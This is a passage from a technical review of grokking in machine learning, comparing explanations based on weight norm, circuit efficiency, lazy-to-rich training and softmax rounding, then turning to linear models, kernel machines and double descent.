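Truong and colleagues tested whether the fall in entropy contributes to generalisation or merely accompanies it. They prevented the fall by mixing the network's internal representations during training, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the weights at the same size as in normal training, the delay was about 8,300 steps, so a change in weight size does not explain the delay. But mixing could have slowed learning in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate entropy as the cause.

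Two other results limit the method. The threshold was about 0.66 for permutations in S5, so researchers would have to watch some networks grok on a new task to find its threshold. Entropy also fell in networks without attention, but they never generalised. Spectral entropy can give a rough warning where researchers have already seen grokking, but a low value does not guarantee that test accuracy will jump.

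## Why does generalisation come so late?

Networks that grok can fit their training data before they have good features, and a slower process then moves them towards features that generalise. Researchers disagree about what that process is, especially whether it depends on weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews the main proposals and finds no unified explanation so far, perhaps because the proposals describe the same process at different levels.

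### Large weights that shrink slowly

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained networks at different fixed norms. If the norm was too small, the networks could not fit the training data. Above a certain norm they always could, but test loss was lowest near one norm, w_c, and higher on both sides.

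Suppose a network starts with a norm w₀ far above w_c. It quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training data but generalise badly. Training loss is then almost zero and barely changes the weights any further, so weight decay becomes the main influence on them. If decay shrinks the weights at a rate γ, the norm reaches w_c after a time of about:

t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

For example, if weight decay removes 0.1% of every weight at each step, the norm takes about 690 steps to halve. At 0.01%, it takes about 6,900.

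Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned to imitate another network. When the starting weights were twice their normal size, weight decay did not affect how long the networks took to fit the training data, but the time they took to generalise was inversely proportional to it. Without weight decay, these networks failed to generalise. Networks with starting weights half the normal size generalised quickly at every level of weight decay.

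Liu and colleagues delayed generalisation on the MNIST digits by using a small training set and large starting weights. The same method also produced delays in judging film reviews and predicting a property of molecules. They also almost eliminated grokking on addition by holding the norm of the weights at a small value. Because these experiments changed the size of the weights directly, they are good evidence that large weights can cause a delay.

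Networks that learn arithmetic also grok when they start with weights of normal size. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the best norm depends on the features. If a network represents the numbers from 0 to p − 1 in a disordered way, its later layers have to learn roughly p² separate pairs, which takes large weights, whereas an orderly representation leaves them only roughly p sums to learn. Weights of a suitable size for the disordered representation are therefore too large for the orderly one.

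Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a similar formula for the number of steps between memorising and generalising:

delay ∝ (1 / ηλ) × ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, so ηλ is the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step. ‖θ_mem‖ is the weight norm when the network has memorised the training set, and ‖θ_post‖ is the norm after it generalises. Truong and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only by a constant factor.

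In 293 training runs, the formula's dependence on weight decay accounted for 97% of the variation in the delay, and its dependence on the learning rate for 92%. Truong and colleagues set the weight decay and learning rate but only measured the norms, so the correlation of 0.91 between the delay and the logarithm of the norm ratio is weaker evidence. The ratio of squared norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, which changes the predicted delay by a factor of only 1.7. As soon as a network had memorised its training set, they could estimate the remaining delay with an average error of about 35%.

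The proof assumes that a network's outputs depend almost linearly on its weights near a solution. The formal condition for this requires a width well above 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the condition is stricter than necessary, because the norm shrank almost exactly as predicted. The law also applies only to training with weight decay.

This law requires the norm to decrease between memorising and generalising, which is hard to reconcile with the same group's work on spectral entropy. In those experiments, Truong and colleagues found that the norm rose and then levelled off, and that networks with high test accuracy had high norms. A formula based on the norm accounted for only 7% of the variation in the time remaining before generalisation, compared with 51% for one based on entropy.

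A more basic objection is that a small weight norm can't be what makes a classifier good. In many networks, doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves the answers unchanged. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out that such a network can implement the same classifier at any norm. A full explanation has to show why training finds better classifiers as the weights shrink. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise describes the causal link between the norm and late generalisation as unclear.

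### Efficient and inefficient circuits

One possible reason is that general rules make better use of a limited weight norm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, both of which fit the training data. A circuit is efficient if it gives the correct answer a high score with a small weight norm.

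Higher scores for correct answers reduce the training loss, but they need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The network can reduce the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit, which produces the same scores with smaller weights, and weakening the less efficient one. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

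Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where training adjusted the strength of two lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all examples and another that was correct only on the training examples. Test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when training could strengthen both tables equally quickly.

Efficiency should depend on the amount of data. A general rule already covers any new example, but a memorising circuit has to store it, which takes more weight. Suppose that memorising requires 0.1 units of squared norm per example and the general rule requires 200 units in total. Memorising then requires less norm than the rule below 2,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

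They tested the two halves of this argument separately. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random answers. To get networks that only generalised, they used large training sets and checked that Fourier features produced more than 95% of the output. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same score, while the generalising ones did not.

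The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network that has generalised is trained further on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and test accuracy should fall. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained transformers on the whole addition table modulo 113 and then on only part of it. Test accuracy stayed high when that part was large enough, but fell to nearly zero below a sharp threshold.

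Varma and colleagues found the same threshold at every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this too, since stronger decay penalises both circuits more without changing which is more efficient. The second training set contained nothing new, so ungrokking differs from the usual case in which networks forget old skills when they train on new data. Varma and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because they predicted it before looking for it and produced it by changing only the data.

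The evidence for a second prediction is weaker. Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and only partly generalise. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might also have generalised fully with more training.

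The theory assumes that networks learn the generalising circuit more slowly, but does not explain why. Varma and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Fitting the data before learning features

The lazy-to-rich explanation addresses this question. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network first fits its training data with the features it happens to start with, and learns better ones later. During the lazy phase, its output for an input x is approximately:

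f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the list of starting weights and w is the list of current weights. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight. These sensitivities stay fixed at their starting values and act as the network's features.

Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazier. If the constant is 100, changing the original output by only 0.01 changes the final output by 1, so the network can fit the data before its features have changed much. Large starting weights have a similar effect, which may be why Liu and colleagues saw a link between the weight norm and the delay in generalisation.

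Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing only the constant, not the starting weights. As they lowered the constant, the delay shrank and eventually disappeared, both in the MNIST task from *Omnigrok* and in a transformer like Nanda and colleagues'. This is strong evidence that laziness can cause the delay, including in a transformer trained with weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues also studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The input x has D dimensions, and the correct output is ½(β · x)², which depends only on how far x extends in one direction, β. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. When the number of examples is between these amounts, the network can generalise only by changing its features, so a lazy network generalises late. They split the test loss into parts and found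 that it first rose because the network was fitting a linear function, and later fell as the network's weights lined up with β.

Delayed generalisation also requires initial features that suit the task poorly, but not too poorly. Kumar and colleagues varied the fit by training on labels from patterns that were easier or harder for the initial network to learn. With the easiest pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th easiest, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised from the available data.

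A two-layer network trained without weight decay on 90% of the addition table modulo 23 still grokked, and its weight norm rose as it did so. Grokking therefore does not always require weight decay or a falling weight norm.

Lyu and colleagues connected laziness to weight decay with a proof. Suppose the starting weights are α times a fixed set of weights, where α is large, and weight decay has strength λ. At first, decay reduces the scale of the weights to αe^(−λt) but hardly changes their direction. While this scale is large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the training data, so the network stays lazy. The scale reaches 1 at about:

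t = (1/λ) ln α

As α becomes very large, the network behaves like one with fixed features until just before this time. Soon afterwards, it starts to maximise its margin, as in the theory that explains why networks learn Fourier features. The time has the same form as in *Omnigrok*, but the proof also resolves the objection about the norm. Shrinking the weights helps because it ends lazy training, which lets the features change.

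The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a network whose outputs start at zero. In experiments with a ReLU network on addition modulo 97, Lyu and colleagues found that larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy, as the theory predicts. With no weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but without a sharp jump.

The late solution can be worse than the early one, an effect Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. They constructed a task in which the fixed features were already suitable. The network reached perfect test accuracy early, but this dropped sharply as the network moved to the maximum-margin solution.

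*Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of bad initialisation, since smaller starting weights or larger target values can remove the delay. However, real networks' features often improve during the plateau, so the networks do not switch cleanly from lazy to rich learning.

### When rounding stops training

A network can also fail to generalise because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied what happens in the softmax, the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities. If answer k has the score z_k, then:

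probability of answer c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(z_k)

In the standard 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. If there are two possible answers and the correct one scores about 17 points higher, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. Training on that example then stops raising the correct answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

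Scores grow this large because a network that already gets every training example right can reduce its loss just by becoming more confident. If the correct answer scores 2 and the only alternative scores 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing the answer, and the network can do this by enlarging its weights.

Prieto and colleagues found that once a network had fitted its training data, its updates pointed largely in this direction. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. They argue that this growth in confidence delays generalisation, and that rounding errors can then stop learning altogether.

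The researchers tested the effect of rounding by training networks without weight decay at different levels of numerical precision. Test accuracy stopped rising at about the point where softmax collapse began. With 64-bit numbers, collapse began later and test accuracy rose further. With 16-bit numbers, collapse began earlier.

More precision did not help when the training set was small. Prieto and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

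s(z) = z + 1 if z ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − z) if z < 0

Without weight decay, a network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax but grokked with the new function. Its weight norm rose considerably as it generalised. The new function changes the loss as well as the rounding, so the comparison between levels of numerical precision is a better test of whether rounding matters.

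To test the cause of the delay, they removed from each update the part that points along the current weights θ:

∇⊥L = ∇L − ((θ · ∇L) / (θ · θ)) θ

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The remaining part is perpendicular to the weights, so it can change what the network computes but can't only scale up the output. Networks trained this way generalised without the long delay, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. With plain gradient descent, a step perpendicular to the weights can't reduce their norm, so these networks didn't need smaller weights to generalise.

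This also suggests why networks with weight decay generalise late. Weight decay opposes the growth in confidence, but at first that growth reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. Other changes to the weights dominate training only once the two effects balance.

### Does grokking need weight decay?

Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without regularisation, which is any method, such as weight decay, that discourages overfitting. Power and colleagues' best-known run generalised without weight decay. The explanations differ in how well they account for these two results:

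| Explanation | Why a network might generalise without weight decay | Why a network might fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Something else shrinks the weights | Nothing moves the weights after memorisation |
| Circuit efficiency | Gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits | Nothing favours the generalising circuit strongly enough |
| Lazy to rich | Features can change without decay | Features change too slowly |
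| Rounding errors | The network generalises before rounding stops it | Rounding stops training first |

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay falls but does not always disappear. Liu and colleagues also infer a hidden form of regularisation, because their network for molecules generalised late without weight decay. Hidden regularisation could explain both results, but neither team measured it directly.

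The lazy-to-rich explanation accounts for Power and colleagues' run more easily. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the change of features, which tends to come later and less sharply without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks might then have generalised with longer training. But Kumar and colleagues' examples without weight decay used squared error as the loss, while Power and Nanda's teams used the softmax. With squared error, scores that are too high increase the loss, so a network can't keep reducing it by becoming more confident.

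Rounding is the most direct explanation of the difference. A smaller training set is easier to memorise, so softmax collapse comes sooner. Power and colleagues trained on half of their table, and Nanda and colleagues on 30% of theirs. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments without weight decay, networks trained on 40% of the table made no progress on new examples, while networks trained on more of it started to generalise before rounding stopped them.

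However, Prieto and colleagues did not repeat the run by Power and colleagues, which also differed in its task and training method. Power and colleagues used 512 examples per step, which adds random noise, while Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set. Adam, the training algorithm in Power and colleagues' run, can also cause sudden spikes in the loss, known as slingshots, which Prieto and colleagues suspect can prevent a complete softmax collapse. The amount of data is therefore a plausible reason for the disagreement, but nobody has isolated its effect in the original experiments.

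Weight decay reliably produces grokking, but it is not essential. The best explanation combines lazy training, which explains how a network can generalise late without weight decay, with rounding errors, which explain why many networks fail to do so.

### A phase transition in the features

The explanations so far concern training time, but features can also appear suddenly as the amount of data changes. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares this to water vapour condensing. In a first-order phase transition, the new state differs sharply from the old one as soon as it appears, and the two can exist side by side, like droplets in vapour.

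Rubin and colleagues analysed two-layer networks trained with weight decay and constant random noise until their statistics settled. In one task, the correct output depends on a single direction in the input. Whether neurons align with that direction depends on:

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions and N is the number of neurons. The strength of the noise is σ², and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the number of examples quadruples u, and widening the network lowers it.

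When u is small, the neurons' weights vary around a state that is not aligned with the useful direction. At a critical value of u, about 30 in the paper's example, some neurons jump to a state strongly aligned with that direction, while the rest stay unaligned. With more data, all the neurons align. In modular addition, the new state consists of Fourier features. The predicted distribution of weights matched that of trained networks well on both sides of the transition.

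This theory predicts how much data a network needs to form a feature, but not how many training steps. To make the problem solvable, Rubin and colleagues also used an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance, although they found similar changes in features with limited data. Their theory is therefore better at explaining why features appear abruptly than why a particular network generalises late.

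There is also evidence against a first-order transition during training. Leon describes a 2025 study, separate from the one on diffusion models, in which Zhang and colleagues estimated how many settings of the weights produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no barrier between memorising and generalising, so a network can drift steadily towards the larger set of solutions that generalise instead of waiting for a chance fluctuation to carry it across. The two results are compatible if features appear abruptly as data increases but a network with enough data can reach them gradually.

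### Changing the geometry of the representation

If networks generalise late because their features take time to form, changing how they represent the data should change the delay. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, added a penalty that makes a layer's activations vary in fewer directions. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest, the penalty for each layer is:

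penalty = μ_(d*+1) + μ_(d*+2) + … + μ_d

The network can use d* of its d directions freely, but pays for any variation in the rest. Kazanskii switched the penalty on after an initial period of ordinary training. With the best settings, it shortened the time to generalise in every task:

| Task | Simple network: steps without and with the penalty | Transformer: steps without and with the penalty |
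|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 362,100 and 6,900 | 66,400 and 33,000 |
| Division modulo 97 | 330,900 and 8,400 | 89,400 and 48,700 |
| Permutations in S5 | 300,200 and 12,800 | 72,600 and 48,900 |

With the penalty, the simple network generalised up to 52 times sooner, but the transformers generalised at most twice as soon. In the simple network trained on addition, whose layers had 128 dimensions, limits of 16 to 64 directions worked well, while limits of eight or fewer made grokking slower and less reliable. Starting the penalty too early also slowed grokking, and making the penalty too strong could prevent it.

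A representation with few dimensions is not enough to make a network generalise quickly. Without the penalty, the effective number of dimensions in the simple network's last hidden layer had halved after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the network did not generalise until about 250,000 to 500,000 steps. Kazanskii does not claim that the number of dimensions is the only cause.

The mixing experiment by Truong and colleagues did the opposite and delayed grokking. They replaced each example's representation with a mix of 90% its own and 10% another example's. When they also matched the weight norm to normal training, two of the 30 networks still had not generalised after 50,000 steps. The penalty and the mixing both show that changing the representation affects when a network generalises, but both could also affect learning in other ways, so neither isolates the effect of the number of dimensions.

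Another geometric change, neural collapse, turns out not to be necessary for generalisation. In neural collapse, examples with the same answer end up with nearly identical activations. Leon reports that Han and colleagues (2025) found this could happen while a network was still memorising, and that suppressing it did not prevent generalisation. Keeping the network away from flat regions did delay generalisation, and in some settings created a delay where there had been none. Power and colleagues had found only a correlation between flatness and test accuracy, so this intervention gives much stronger support to their suspicion that flatness matters.

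## Do grokking and feature learning always go together?

Grokking and feature learning do not always go together. Test accuracy can rise late in a model whose features never change, and a network can learn the same features with or without a delay. In modular addition, Fourier features form during the plateau. To test whether every late jump means that a network has found new features, researchers have used simpler models, where they can keep the features fixed or supply them from the start.

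### Linear models with distracting inputs

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its features are its inputs, so it cannot learn new ones. Miller and colleagues trained such a model on two examples to tell whether a number x is positive, and it grokked. The model received x and three extra inputs, x², x³ and sin(100x). Its starting weight was 0.0005 for x and 0.9 for each of the others.

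The model soon fitted its training examples, but validation accuracy was clearly below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000. It caught up at around epoch 2,000, as weight decay shrank the three extra weights. Without weight decay, it had not caught up after a million epochs. The delay disappeared when the model started with all its weight on x. This setup was contrived, but the same delay can occur in a more natural one.

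Suppose the correct answer y is either 1 or −1. One input is informative and always equals 3y. Another 1,000 nuisance inputs are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, unrelated to y. The model's output is

f = θy + w · z

Here z is the list of nuisance inputs, w is the list of their weights, and θ is three times the weight on the informative input. The model answers 1 if f is positive and −1 otherwise. On a new example, w · z is random noise whose standard deviation is the norm of w. The test accuracy, in a formula that Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, use for a similar model, is therefore

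test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s.

The model trains on 100 examples with squared error, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.01. The informative weight starts at zero, and the nuisance weights start at random values with standard deviation 0.1. Each input has 1,001 dimensions, but 100 examples span at most 100 independent directions. Gradient descent adjusts the weights along those directions and fits every training example within about 150 steps. By then θ is about 0.5, and the nuisance inputs supply the other half of each training answer.

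In the remaining 901 directions, the random starting weights still have a norm of about 3. They do not affect the training examples, which do not extend that way, but they add noise to the output for new ones. Only weight decay acts on these leftover weights, and it removes 0.01% of them per step:

| Step | Norm of the leftover weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.0 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 67% |
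| 20,000 | 0.41 | 87% |
| 30,000 | 0.15 | 99% |

Training accuracy is 100% throughout, and θ stays near 0.5. The model already uses the informative input by step 150, so the later rise in test accuracy comes from removing noise.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that this kind of delay can occur in ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) over any fixed set of features. The theorem requires enough examples, many more features than examples, and weak weight decay. The training data determine how quickly the model fits its examples, but only weight decay shrinks the leftover weights, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the time the model takes to generalise. With 100 examples, 1,000 random features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 12,000 steps.

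Xu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 10,000 ReLU neurons and kept its random first layer frozen, so its internal features could not change. Its test loss still fell long after its training loss did.

A late fall in test loss does not even guarantee that a model has learned its task. In Xu and colleagues' ridge regression experiments, the correct outputs were so small that a model could always output zero and have a test loss of about 0.001. They counted a model as generalising once its loss fell below 0.01, which could happen just because its random starting weights shrank towards zero.

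### Delays without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob found a delay that does not depend on weight decay. In their model, the informative input is weak, and its weight is the product of two trainable numbers, u and v. Training changes each in proportion to the other, so the product grows slowly while both are small. Meanwhile, the nuisance weights fit most of the training set, but not all of it, because there are fewer nuisance inputs than examples. The remaining error keeps increasing θ. The delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the informative input.

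In this model, learning to use the informative input and generalising can happen at quite different times. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance inputs, θ must reach 0.83 for a test accuracy of 95%. With 395 nuisance inputs, close to the interpolation threshold, it must reach 0.94. At θ = 0.8, the model would get 91% of new examples right with 360 nuisance inputs, but only 67% with 395. Strong weight decay can keep θ below the required level forever.

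Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, traced another delay in generalization to one parameter, the bias. They trained a linear classifier without weight decay on two classes whose best boundary passes through the origin, so the ideal bias is zero. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the updates. If most of them belong to one class, they pull the bias away from zero, which shifts the boundary off the origin.

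The size of this shift is |b| / ‖w‖, where b is the bias and w the list of weights. The shift shrinks towards zero as the weights grow, but slowly, because their norm grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Once the bias has settled, the shift that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps to halve. This model generalises as its weight norm rises, which is the opposite of the weight-norm explanation of grokking.

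### Gaussian processes

Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian processes, statistical models that base their predictions on how similar a new example is to the training examples. Training adjusts the models' lengthscales, which determine how far apart two examples must be along each input variable to count as different.

One task was sparse parity, with three useful inputs and 37 random ones. The lengthscales shrank for the useful inputs and grew for the random ones, so the model was learning which inputs to ignore. This is a simple form of feature learning. Gaussian processes are therefore weaker evidence than linear models that grokking can occur without feature learning. Grokking disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that penalises complex models.

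Irrelevant inputs can delay generalisation in neural networks too. Miller and colleagues added 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

### When the right features are not enough

If a model generalises late because it lacks the right features, supplying them should remove the delay. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, found that the outcome can depend on which other features the model has. They gave a linear model fixed waves of the form

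cos(2π(ra + sb)/97) and sin(2π(ra + sb)/97)

for all whole numbers r and s between −M and M. They trained only the readout, on subtraction modulo 97, using 3,763 of the 9,409 pairs. The answer depends on just one frequency pair, r = 1 and s = −1, which was always among the features. A larger M added only irrelevant waves:

| Number of features | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,089 | 100% |
| 2,401 | 91% |
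| 3,249 | 51% |
| 4,225 | 18.5% |
| About 6,400 | 7% |

None of these models grokked. They either generalised without a delay or never generalised fully. With 2,401 features, for example, test accuracy levelled off at 91% by about step 10,000 and did not rise again.

Over the whole table the waves are unrelated, but in a limited sample they overlap by chance, which makes it harder to separate the correct wave from the others. Weight decay then makes the error permanent. If the training examples vary with strength μ along some direction, and λ is the weight decay, the trained model keeps this fraction of its error along that direction:

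λ / (μ + λ)

Kam and colleagues used λ = 0.01, so the model keeps about 1% of the error in directions where μ = 1 but 91% where μ = 0.001. Extra features put more of the correct answer in directions with small μ. Longer training does not reduce this error, because it is present even in the solution that minimises loss plus penalty.

Kam and colleagues conclude that the structure of the features determines whether a model groks. Their main test started with 4,225 features and switched off all but 1,089, which raised accuracy from 18.5% to 100%. But in a linear model, switching a feature off is the same as removing it, so the test does not separate the effect of the features' structure from the effect of their number.

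The contrast with random features relies on results from Xu and colleagues, who used much weaker weight decay and measured loss instead of accuracy. Their theorem also appears to require far more training examples for features like these than Kam and colleagues had, so the two results do not conflict. Kam and colleagues expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero. Their experiment is better evidence for the simpler claim that a model can have exactly the feature it needs from the start and still fail to generalise.

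### The same features with and without a delay

Manning-Coe and colleagues asked whether networks that grok end up with different features from networks that learn steadily. They changed only the scale of the starting weights, keeping the data, architecture and weight decay the same. They recorded when training accuracy and test accuracy each came within 5% of their maximum. A run counted as grokking if the gap between these times was longer than the time taken to fit the training data. For example, a network that fitted its training data in 100 epochs counted as grokking if it took more than 200 epochs to generalise.

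The magnetic-grid classifier began to grok when its starting weights were about three times their normal size. In both the grokked and the steadily trained versions, the activation of every final-layer neuron rose or fell almost exactly in line with the grid's energy.

The networks might instead have used magnetisation, the sum of all the spins. Manning-Coe and colleagues made this harder by including ordered grids with unusually low magnetisation, which a network relying on that sum would misclassify. They wanted one dominant feature so that the comparison would be clean, but this also gave the two kinds of network less room to differ.

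For addition modulo 113, grokking began when the starting weights were about 0.4 times their normal size. Networks that grokked and networks that trained steadily both learned Fourier features, with each neuron mostly using the sine and cosine of one frequency. The mean inverse participation ratio was 0.43 in grokked networks and 0.53 in steadily trained ones, close to the 0.5 expected for a sine and cosine of equal strength. These averages do not show whether the two kinds of network used the same frequencies or combined them in the same way.

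The larger difference was in how many weights the networks needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues removed the smallest weights in each layer, a little at a time, and measured test accuracy at each stage. If A is the average accuracy over all fractions removed, from none to all, then:

compressibility = 1 / (1 − A)

A network that made no errors until it had lost 80% of its weights, and then got everything wrong, would score 5. If the drop came at 90% instead, it would score 10.

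For addition, all the grokked networks had similar scores. Steadily trained networks became more compressible as the starting weights got smaller, but their training loss also rose. In the most extreme case, the team removed 95% of a network's weights and its accuracy fell by only 5%. They report that this was five times the compression achieved in grokking.

That figure overstates the effect of avoiding grokking. The most compressible networks also had ten times the usual weight decay. Their inverse participation ratio was almost ten times lower, a sign that their Fourier features were breaking down, so they are poor examples of the same features stored more efficiently. The less extreme networks are better examples, but even their advantage disappeared with 200 examples per training step instead of 64. In the magnet task, compressibility had no clear relationship with the starting weights.

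In both kinds of addition network, compressibility peaked soon after test accuracy rose, then fell as the neurons became more concentrated on single frequencies. A network that has just generalised can therefore be easier to compress than it is later, when its features are cleaner.

### Feature learning without a neural network

The clearest case of new features causing a late jump comes from a model that is not a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, studied recursive feature machines, which add feature learning to a kernel machine. An ordinary kernel machine compares examples with a fixed measure of similarity. A recursive feature machine updates that measure by repeating three steps:

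1. Fit the training examples exactly, using a similarity such as k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)². The matrix M determines which combinations of inputs matter, and at first it treats them all alike.
2. Calculate how the predictions f respond to small changes in each input, and average over the n training examples: G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Replace M with the square root of G.

In arithmetic modulo 61, training loss was zero in every round. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss barely changed, and then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. M had been changing gradually from the start. Only M carries over from one round to the next, so the change in features must have caused the jump.

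For addition, the parts of M that compare the two input numbers became circulant, which means that each entry depends only on the difference between its column and its row, modulo 61. This structure helps because of how it compares pairs of numbers. At first, two pairs are similar only if they have a number in the same position. With a circulant matrix, two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) that share no number have the following value of xᵀMx′, apart from a constant:

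c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b)

Here c(k) is the matrix entry for the difference k. If the pairs have the same sum, then a − b′ = a′ − b, so the two terms are equal. Modulo 7, for example, (1, 4) and (2, 3) both add up to 5, and the expression is c(−2) + c(−2). The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 5) have different sums, and the expression is c(−4) + c(−2). If the entries are random with an average of zero, the square of this expression is, on average, twice as large when the two entries are equal as when they are unrelated. Pairs with the same answer therefore tend to be more similar, and the machine can use one to predict the other.

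This reasoning works for almost any circulant matrix, and Mallinar and colleagues confirmed it with a randomly generated one. Ordinary kernel machines that used it learned modular addition without any feature learning, and did better than machines that learned their own features. Transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix also helped neural networks. Trained on 17.5% of the table, they reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay, while networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000.

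The learned features are closely related to the Fourier algorithm, since any circulant matrix can be broken down into waves. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes exactly that algorithm. Their proof covers a machine that they constructed, with a separate matrix for each possible answer and the complete table as training data. They only conjectured that recursive feature machines learn the algorithm, though the matrices that these machines learn make this likely. Truong and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as a proof that the machines learn the algorithm.

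Mallinar and colleagues also argue that grokking cannot depend in general on weight norms, efficient circuits or a switch from lazy to rich training. Their machine has no network weights to shrink, and its features improve from the first round. Those explanations can still be correct for particular neural networks.

### What researchers can infer from a late jump

A late jump in test accuracy is evidence that a model has started to handle new examples differently, but the cause may be new features, less noise from irrelevant weights or a corrected bias. A network whose test accuracy rises gradually may have learned the same features as one that groks. Features can also reorganise without a jump, as in Truong and colleagues' networks without attention.

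Two experiments can help identify the cause of a delay in generalization. The first freezes the features and trains only the readout. If test accuracy still jumps late, the delay does not require feature learning. The second supplies the suspected features at the start. If the delay disappears, their absence was probably the cause, although Kam and colleagues' results show that a model can also fail this test because it has too many irrelevant features. For modular arithmetic, the second experiment agrees with direct measurements of the features, which is good reason to link grokking to feature learning. A test curve alone is not enough to make the same link for a new task.

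## Are grokking and double descent the same process?

Both grokking, a late jump in accuracy, and double descent, which involves a peak in test error, can occur in models that learn no features. Several researchers nevertheless explain both by one process, in which a network learns patterns that generalise badly before it learns ones that generalise well. The evidence for this is fairly good when double descent occurs over training time, but the simplest cases of double descent over model size have a different cause.

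### Why test error peaks in linear regression

If a linear regression has more input variables than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the training answers exactly. Minimum-norm regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose that the correct answer always equals the first input, and that the model has two training examples:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Recorded answer |
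|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 (should be 1) |
| Example B | 1 | 1.1 | −1 | 1 |

The next table shows what happens as the model uses more of the inputs. The test error is the average squared error on new examples whose inputs are unrelated and have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Inputs used | Weights | Smallest σ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 0.0025 |
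| 1 and 2 | 2.10, −1.00 | 0.05 | 2.21 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.53 |

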